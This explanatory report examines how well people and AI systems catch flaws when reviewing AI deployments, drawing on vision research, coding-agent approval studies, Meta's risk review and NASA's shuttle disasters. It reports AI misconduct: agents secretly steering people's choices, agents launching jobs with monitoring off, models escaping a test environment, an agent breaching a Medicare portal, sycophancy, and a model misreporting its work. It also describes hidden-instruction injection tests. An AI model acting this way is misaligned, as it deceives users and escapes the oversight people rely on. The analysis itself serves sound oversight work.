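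Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer. Readers missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic but 12 percent in the session. Because the images were the same, the clinic's cases can't have been harder. But a research session differs from a working day in other ways, such as the number of interruptions, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

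People can also catch common problems while missing rare ones. Mitroff and Biggs studied a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players spotted 27 percent of these items, but 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Someone reviewing AI tools who regularly finds missing privacy notices might therefore overlook a rarer flaw, such as a tool that makes most of its errors on one group of claimants.

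One explanation is that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyze the effect as such a shift in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. A standard model of detection shows why the shift can be reasonable. Suppose the reviewer's impression of how dangerous a file is varies randomly along a bell curve, and flawed files score three standard deviations higher on average than sound ones. The reviewer objects to any file that scores above a set threshold.

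If half the files are flawed, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by setting the bar halfway between the two averages, and misses about 7 percent of the flawed files. If only 1 percent are flawed, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by setting the bar much higher.

| Bar used on 1,000 files, 10 of them flawed | Flawed files missed | Sound files wrongly stopped | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
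| Halfway between the averages | About 1 | About 66 | About 67 |
| Set to make the fewest mistakes | About 5 | About 1 | About 6 |

The higher bar cuts total mistakes by about nine-tenths but lets half the flawed files through. That makes sense only if the two kinds of mistake do equal harm. In a benefits agency, wrongly stopping a file might take up a few hours of the project team's time, while missing a flaw might leave hundreds of people without their payments. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the bar should stay halfway even when only 1 percent of files are flawed. An agency that judges its reviewers by how rarely they object without cause pushes them toward the higher bar.

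Attention also plays a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. Some laboratory misses also happen because people answer too quickly, and they realize their mistake if they get a chance to correct it.

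The effect is hard to remove, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it "particularly stubborn". According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. It also produced more false alarms. Slower responses did not help in the laboratory, so restoring three hours per case may not restore the old detection rate. Seeded cases resemble the remedy that worked, since they make flaws more common and can give reviewers feedback.

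### From images to proposals

The miss rates in the experiments above are poor estimates of how often an AI review board would miss a problem, because none of the experiments tested proposal review. Searching an image takes seconds and usually ends in a yes or no, while a reviewer can spend hours on a proposal, ask the project team questions and call in an expert.

An experiment that did use proposals found nearly the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), volunteers acted as members of an institutional review board and judged studies that ranged from highly ethical to highly unethical. As the researchers gradually reduced the share of unethical studies, the volunteers became stricter and began to call innocuous studies unethical, as Gilbert explained to the Harvard Gazette (2018). In the same series of experiments, people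 widened their definitions in this way even when the researchers warned them about it or paid them to resist.

The two findings probably concern different parts of a reviewer's job. The volunteers had to decide how bad a visible feature of a proposal was, whereas radiologists have to find a small, easily missed sign. Reviewers of AI proposals do both. After months without a serious problem, a reviewer might object to trivial wording in a privacy notice and still miss the line about the tool reordering the claims queue. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI reviewers, but it fits both sets of results.

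The volunteers also had no backlog and no project team waiting for an answer. Their growing strictness is a good reason to doubt that rarity alone makes reviewers lenient, but it is little evidence of how reviewers behave when their managers want quick approvals.

### Approving what AI agents do

Evidence from coding agents is closer to everyday AI review, because people approve the agents' actions one after another and nearly all are harmless. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code originally asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

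Users approved 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two percent of users had either used a mode that skips these requests or turned off requests for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

Approving 97 percent of commands could be correct, since most are routine. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether to block an action, on the same commands. Anthropic's published totals imply the following breakdown.

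| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89 percent. Testers blocked about 17 percent of those that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who worked through many requests may have been less careful from the start.

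Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers may also have been careless because a bad command in the test environment could not destroy anything of their own. But even if developers working on their own files caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

People review more critically in other settings. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan, but they show that the same people do not approve everything by reflex. A plan describes a whole piece of work, and users see far fewer plans than permission requests. This suggests that AI reviewers will do better with a few complete proposals than with many small changes in a row.

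Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people asked to approve AI agents' actions do a good job at first, then "an okay job", and "pretty quickly" a poor one. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports his alternative, "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, logs record on whose behalf it acted, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for any outage it causes. Amazon also limits what each agent can do, with fixed bans on destructive actions and narrower permissions for particular tasks.

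Brandwine argues from experience and analogy and gives no detection rates, but Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention. Amazon's alternative combines limits on permissions, which can prevent an accident, with clear responsibility, which may make people more careful about what they deploy. But clear responsibility mostly helps after something has gone wrong, which is too late for a claimant who has lost a payment.

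Careful people can also fail because they cannot see enough. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed scientists testing AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that to oversee a system effectively, people must know what it can do, see its actions, control its behavior, and have a chance to intervene in time. Builders often supply an approval button, which gives people a chance to intervene, but neglect the knowledge and visibility they need to decide when to use it.

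In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine them, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists noticed the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps. But there can be a lot to examine. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one geography question.

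They also warn that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent, and that a person with formal responsibility but little control ends up taking the blame for failures. Their fieldwork can't establish how often this happens, but it shows why an organization should ask what its approvers could see before concluding that they were careless.

### Meta's Risk Review

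If people are this fallible, a company might reasonably let AI read proposals first. Meta is the best-documented example, though much of the documentation comes from leaks and from Meta itself. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Before the change, human risk assessors had to approve a new feature before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new process, a team would fill out a questionnaire, instantly receive a decision listing risks and requirements, and confirm before launch that it had met the requirements. People would review a project if it raised new risks or if the team wanted more feedback, but not by default.

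Current and former employees objected. One former executive told NPR that launching more products faster, "with less rigorous scrutiny and opposition", would create higher risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and the company does not evaluate them mainly on privacy. Krieger accepted that automation could streamline reviews but said quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. Krieger also said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking that missed significant risks.

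Meta said that it automates only low-risk decisions and audits those that no person assesses. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that NPR had mischaracterized the plans. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," Sherman said, but he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. He said that staff work out in advance which decisions they can write down as rules, software applies those rules, and anything the rules do not cover goes to a person.

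The two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests. If staff write a rule that products must delete location data after 90 days, people have made that decision. But software still has to work out from a team's answers whether a product collects location data. If the software misses that, the rule is never applied. The accounts do differ on human review. In Sherman's example, a product passes through automated rules before a final human review, while on the slide NPR saw, human review was the exception.

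Meta's own March 2026 account is closer to the slide on this point. It calls for a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". AI fills in documents, identifies applicable requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems. AI makes the first pass in most cases, while experts double-check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact cases.

How useful the double-checking is depends on how long experts spend on it. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. If the total were 30,000, spending ten minutes on each would take 5,000 hours, or a year's work for two or three people. Spending three hours on each would take 90,000 hours, or a year's work for about 45 people. Meta has not published how long its experts spend or what share of the AI's conclusions they examine.

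Meta has published no detection rates for either the old process or the new one. Outsiders do not know how often experts overturn an AI first pass, how many automated approvals the company audits, or what those audits find. Meta says the program is faster and more accurate, but outsiders cannot judge its accuracy without these figures. The old process is not a safe benchmark either. A former employee told NPR that outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly found problems the company should have taken more seriously, and human reviewers had handled nearly all of those launches.

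Critics also argue that an AI reviewer would repeat the company's old mistakes. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the advocacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) say that a model trained on Meta's past decisions would learn to approve whatever the company used to approve. They cite chatbots that held sexual conversations with minors. This is a serious concern for any system that learns from past approvals, but less so for one that applies new rules written by people.

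Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji go further and argue that AI cannot identify new risks because it can only repeat patterns. That claim looks weak now that AI agents have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Their point about who sets the standard is stronger. Meta's leadership writes the reviewer's instructions, and even a very capable reviewer will approve a dangerous product if those instructions treat the danger as acceptable.

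### Automation bias and shared blind spots

Experts who check an AI's work are also susceptible to automation bias. The risk grows as the AI improves, because a reviewer who has found it right 99 times has little reason to look hard at the hundredth case. In a survey of 230 US bank professionals reported by American Banker, 34 percent chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety programs, making it the most common answer. The survey did not measure how often they miss errors.

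A trial of AI agents and human participants, reported in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring the effect. In 86 percent of cases, people chose the option their agent had secret instructions to favor. This figure is not an exact measure of the agent's influence, because it does not show how often people would have chosen the same option without help. It is still a reason to have reviewers record their own rating before they see the software's.

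The problem gets worse if one model does several jobs. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to draft a proposal for a tool that sorts claims by complexity, choose the proposal's risk tier and check the result. The model misses that the tool delays payments to people with complicated lives, so it leaves the delay out of the draft, assigns a low tier and does not catch the omission when it checks. The agency's file records three separate steps, although all of them relied on the same model's judgment.

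If two checks each miss 10 percent of serious flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent get past both. If they make the same mistakes, the second check catches nothing new and 10 percent get through. Real checks usually fall between these extremes. Checking with a different model helps only if that model fails on different cases, and models from different companies may still share much of their training material.

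People and software can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, or 13.6 percent. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too, so adding the testers would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

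An AI reviewer also reads text written by people who want its approval. A team could phrase a proposal to suit the model or hide instructions in an attachment. Some systems resist hidden instructions well. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the comparable safeguard in its Codex agent, 5.83 percent succeeded. But flattering descriptions are harder to define than hidden commands, and a project team needs only a flattering description to get a low tier.

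### The case for AI reviewers

The best argument for AI review is that it can read everything to the same standard every time. A human reviewer can't remember hundreds of data protection laws or reread each product whenever its code changes. Software can do both, according to Meta, which would help catch uses that change after approval. Software also doesn't tire. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught the same share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on, while the share caught by humans fell.

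AI can also make human review more effective. Suppose a team has 150 hours to review the 300 proposals that arrive in a week, 15 of which are seriously flawed.

| | People read everything | AI reads first |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that people read | 300 | 40 |
| Time for each | 30 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| Flawed proposals among them | 15 (5%) | 13 (33%) |
| Share of those that people catch | 50% | 80% |
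| Serious flaws found | 7 or 8 | 10 or 11 |

These invented figures illustrate how the advantage arises. The reviewers get more time for each proposal, and the low-prevalence effect should weaken because flaws are no longer rare among the proposals they read. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the flawed proposals the AI passes to them, the combination catches more than unaided reading as long as the AI flags more than 62.5 percent of all flawed proposals, which here means at least ten of the 15.

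Consistency is valuable only when the standard is right. If one of six human reviewers misunderstands a rule, the other five still apply it correctly, whereas an error in a single model affects every proposal the rule covers. But an organization can test a model on thousands of old cases in an afternoon and correct it for all future ones, which it can't do with a committee. Before hardening auto mode, Anthropic had the safety organization Apollo Research attack it with synthetic failures. After Anthropic made changes, the classifier's miss rate across those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, and it also fell on a subset the company had never seen.

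The case for letting AI do the first review is strong where someone has measured what it misses. Anthropic has published such measurements for commands in a coding tool's auto mode, but Meta has published none for judgments about privacy, young people or public safety, which are harder and more contestable. Even with auto mode, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

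### What people review at frontier developers

The companies that build the most capable models have gone furthest in letting AI check AI. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research estimate that people review less than 0.01 percent of what AI agents do inside these companies. They based the estimate on figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released voluntarily.

OpenAI's figures imply that monitoring software sent between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its coding agents' work sessions for further review. On the internal platform Anthropic uses most, its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those flagged, or one in 2,000, and the rest go no further than AI filters and summaries. The flag rate implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most about one in a million.

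A tiny share is not alarming in itself, because most of the transcripts record routine coding and 50 well-chosen ones could be worth more than a million picked at random. The share matters less than whether the 50 include the most dangerous transcripts, and the evidence on that is poor. Apollo Research has tested both companies' automated checks by planting failures in real agent sessions, but no company has published a similar test of the human review that follows. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarization and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

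Monitoring also has gaps. The monitors may miss the same problems as the agents they watch, and OpenAI's agents have launched some jobs with monitoring switched off. People can catch what the monitors miss only if some of it reaches them.

An emergency can also create a backlog. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 transcripts a week, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues accept that staff could work faster in a crisis, though perhaps not fast enough. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That response would look excellent in statistics on how soon review begins, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

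### Teams of agents and diffusion of responsibility

Companies sometimes add more AI reviewers to make up for one reviewer's weaknesses. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave safely alone also do so in a team. They gave the same software task to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers who each built one part.

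One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to meet a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both was impossible because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

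Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for two weaker ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four. A company cannot assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

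Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had noticed it. Across the five models, controlling for these three behaviors reduced a single agent's advantage over a team from 24 points to 4. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

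Extra review did not reliably bring the teams back to the single agent's level, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. In each case, a programmer could not finish a task until the reviewer approved it, so every piece of finished work had passed a review.

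The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and authority to change any part of it. Having a lead made the team more likely to test and repair the program, and the specification seems to have made the programmers more cautious in general.

All the agents were Claude models building software, not reviewing proposals. But many organizations divide AI review in a similar way, with separate checks for privacy, security and legal compliance. Each check can be sound while nobody asks whether the benefits agency's new tool should decide who gets paid first. One reviewer needs to be responsible for the whole use, with the authority to send any part of it back.

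## How uneventful approvals lower the standard

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after liftoff in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Critics of AI companies now often use the term, though the process is harder to demonstrate at these companies than at NASA.

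### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's booster rockets consisted of several segments, with pairs of rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. The designers did not expect the gas to damage the rings. When it did, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, responded in a sequence that Vaughan found repeated over several years:

1. Engineers found something unexpected. After the second flight, in November 1981, they discovered that gas had eroded one of the rings.
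2. They worked out why it was acceptable. They cut away more of a ring than the gas had eroded, and it still sealed at about three times the pressure in a booster. Each joint also had a second ring as a backup.
3. The shuttle flew again and landed safely, which seemed to confirm the argument.
4. The limit widened. In 1984, after more erosion, NASA approved a launch on the understanding that some erosion might occur. Damage below a calculated maximum no longer counted as a surprise.

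In April 1985, gas burned through a primary ring in a shuttle booster's nozzle joint and damaged the backup. NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, but its booster manager waived it before each later flight. Officials spoke of a "safety factor of three" because gas on an earlier flight had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which rings failed in tests. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that something was wrong and could not count as a margin of safety.

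Vaughan's main point is that these people followed the rules. They recorded the damage, discussed it in formal reviews and used an authorized procedure to waive the constraint. Barkett and colleagues contrast her account with the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly risk other people's lives. The managers at NASA and Thiokol sincerely believed the launch was safe. An auditor who checked only whether they had followed procedure would have found little to object to.

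On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the freezing temperatures forecast for the morning. They wanted to wait for at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. That launch had produced the worst gas leak past a primary ring, but another leak had occurred at 75°F, so their case looked inconsistent. NASA required arguments in its reviews to be backed by numbers, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. Engineers had needed to show that a launch was safe years earlier, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe.

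NASA changed its safety organization after the accident, but the pattern returned. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry, killing seven more astronauts. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held NASA's culture as responsible as the foam. The shuttle's specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, but the board reported that it had done so on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable images. Because the shuttles kept landing, NASA had come to treat foam damage as a repair job between flights. Engineers who wanted images of Columbia's wing while it was in orbit had to prove there was a danger before managers would request them.

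### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of failing, and one result does not affect the next. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Record with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
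|---|---|
| 24 shuttle flights before Challenger | About 12% |
| 87 flights between Challenger and Columbia | About 3.4% |
| 300 approvals | About 1% |
| 3,000 approvals | About 0.1% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the record alone cannot establish that. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 straight successes was still 79 percent, so the record gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure. The program eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

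An agency with 300 trouble-free AI approvals cannot rule out that 1 percent of its approvals are harmful. This uncertainty matters more as the number of approvals grows. If the agency approves 10,000 uses the next year because of that record, a 1 percent rate would mean 100 harmful uses.

The formula also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Challenger lifted off at 36°F, much colder than at any earlier launch, so the 24 successes were poor evidence about how it would perform that morning. Likewise, 300 uneventful approvals of tools for summarizing meetings are poor evidence about the first tool that decides whose claim gets paid.

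NASA had better evidence than its list of safe landings. The engineers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, the seals between booster segments. When the presidential commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. An AI program that records only disasters makes the same mistake. Errors that staff caught in time, or that happened to hurt nobody, are more frequent than disasters and can reveal a pattern much sooner.

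A clean record is even weaker evidence when harm is slow to appear or goes unreported. If only a share *d* of failures would have come to light by now, the bound rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*). Suppose harm takes a year to surface, half of an agency's 300 approvals are less than a year old, and people report two-fifths of the harm from the older half. Then *d* is 0.2 and the bound is 5 percent, so the agency could have 15 harmful uses in operation and no complaints.

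Rapid growth makes this problem worse. If approvals double every year, the latest year accounts for more than half of all approvals so far, and those approvals have had the least time to go wrong. The program can look safer per approval simply because it is growing.

Reporting delays also affect serious incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Government records would therefore have shown no breach for about three months. OpenAI later apologized for its response to breaches of Australian government systems (Young, 2026, *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*).

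### From spaceflight to AI companies

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 studies of normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. According to Barkett and colleagues, the review found consistent evidence of it in every industry. Vaughan's account therefore applies beyond NASA. But researchers applying an idea usually look where they expect to find it, so the review can't establish how common normalization of deviance is or how often it leads to an accident.

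Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to AI developers, arguing that four conditions that preceded earlier disasters are now present together: pressure to release products, false assurance from past success, barriers to the flow of safety information, and weakened independent oversight. They offer evidence for each, but developers' recent behavior does not fully fit their argument.

Pressure to release is the easiest factor to establish. A handful of companies compete to build the best models, and a safety test that finds a problem can delay a product. But companies sometimes slow down despite this pressure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some of its work the next month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing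 some releases, though neither was stopping.

False assurance arises when a company releases a model without trouble and gains confidence in both the model and the tests it passed. The company may then trust a later, more capable model because it passed the same tests. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof", so that each more capable model needs its own evidence of safety. The arithmetic above supports this advice, since a developer has released far fewer models than NASA had flown shuttle missions.

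Vaughan called the barriers to information "structural secrecy". The division of work can keep a warning from the people who could act on it, even when nobody hides anything. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, operators had learned to handle minor faults with informal workarounds, and so had never reported them for analysis. At AI companies, the main evidence comes from safety researchers who resigned and complained publicly that products took priority. Their accounts deserve weight, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff.

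Oversight is weak because developers write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide what to do about the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. One exception to the trend toward less scrutiny is a pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026. Four outside organizations, including Apollo Research and METR, evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing results, but outside assessment does not in itself give these organizations independent authority to stop a release.

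These conditions make normalization of deviance more likely at AI companies but do not show that it is happening. Showing that would require tracing a series of decisions, as Vaughan did, and finding a standard that loosened after each uneventful result. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence fits both drift and companies learning under difficult conditions.

Lowered standards are also harder to detect in AI than they were in Vaughan's study of NASA. NASA had a written design standard, so Vaughan could see when people departed from it. Many AI practices began without an agreed standard, and whatever companies did first became normal. A reviewer who approves an undertested agent in 2026 may be repeating a poor practice from 2024 rather than lowering a standard.

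### Rehberger's warning about AI agents

Security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument about AI agents in December 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argued that companies increasingly let agents take consequential actions based on text that nobody has checked, which may include an attacker's hidden instructions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax and may drop human oversight entirely. They come to mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for strong security.

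Attackers make a clean record even less informative than it was for the shuttle. The chance of an O-ring failure didn't depend on whether anyone would profit from it, but a criminal might ignore an agent while it only drafts letters and attack as soon as it can issue payments. The earlier record would then cover a period when hardly anyone had tried to attack the agent.

Deliberate attacks are much better evidence of security. In the test described earlier, none of 720 hidden-instruction attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in a coding tool. If the attempts are treated as independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4 percent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 500 attempts would still have about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

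Rehberger identifies the right error in reasoning, but argues from security experience and does not measure how many companies have relaxed their controls, or whether they did so because nothing had gone wrong.

### Objections to the theory

The best-known cases all ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which they seldom do for organizations that had no accident. Suppose 1,000 organizations relax a safety rule after a quiet year and ten of them later have an accident. Only 1 percent of the organizations that relaxed the rule had an accident, but someone who studied only those ten would find a relaxed rule in every case and might conclude that relaxing rules is very dangerous. The cases can therefore show how standards slip, but not how often this leads to harm.

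Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and engineers regularly found faults in them. Stopping every launch until someone had fully explained each fault would have ended the program. This is one reason Vaughan does not treat the managers as villains.

Relaxing a rule can also be a sensible response to evidence. For decades, US regulators generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flying time of an airport in case an engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began allowing approved operators two hours, and in 1988 three. Jet engines had become much more reliable by then, and the FAA measured this directly by counting how often they shut down in flight. An operator could lose the permission if the rate rose too high.

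NASA followed a similar procedure when it accepted damaged seals. Engineers ran tests, calculated a margin and got approval from the proper officials. But NASA had two dozen flights to go on, while airlines had enormous numbers of engine hours. The FAA relaxed its rule because engines were failing less often, whereas NASA relaxed its limit after the seals had begun to fail in ways their designers had not predicted.

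### How to tell learning from drift

The timing of changes to a developer's safety policies can help distinguish learning from drifting standards. Barkett and colleagues propose coding each revision as stricter or looser and comparing its date with other events. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, but looser ones should follow competitors' moves if its standards are drifting.

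Suppose a company loosens its rules 20 times, and 40 percent of the days in that period fall within a month after a competitor's major release. By chance, about eight of the changes would fall on those days. If 16 did, coincidence would be a poor explanation, because chance would produce 16 or more only about three times in 10,000. The test stops working if competitors release models so often that almost every day falls within a month after a release. Researchers would then need internal documents that give the reasons for each change.

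OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises to confirm first that the risks have changed. Even so, a competitor's lack of safeguards does not make OpenAI's own model safer, so relaxing the requirements for this reason would be closer to letting standards drift than to learning.

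A review office can test whether its standard has dropped by keeping a set of proposals it once refused and occasionally having current reviewers judge them without seeing the earlier decision. If they now approve a chatbot that the office refused three years ago for lack of testing in Spanish, someone should be able to justify the change with evidence, such as a new study showing that the chatbot works well in Spanish, and not just with the lack of complaints about similar chatbots the office has approved.

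The office should also set its limit before it sees the results. If a team agrees that an error rate above 2 percent will stop a launch, then measures 3 percent and argues that 3 percent is tolerable, it repeats what NASA did with the seals. The team may be right, but it should have to produce evidence it did not have when it chose 2 percent.

Tests sometimes have to change, which makes comparisons harder. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it also ran the new versions on GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released, according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). This lets people compare later models with GPT-6 Astra on the same tests.

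### Two release decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI has described two cases in which staff had concerns about a model before release. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it. In September 2026 it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra before launch.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of an update that made its model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

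Automated tests of OpenAI's GPT‑4o update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, though they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it used its tests of deception and hallucination mostly to track progress and did not block launches over them. It considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease, then released it because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

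The best evidence for the second decision is what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters. Zeff (2026) interviewed Jain for the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at completing long tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had or hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead. It sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

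| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before release | Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off | Worse test results than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within authorized tasks |
| Reasons to release | Good automated tests and a positive response from trial users | Better at long tasks and at writing |
| Decision | Released, with withdrawal beginning four days later | Not released |

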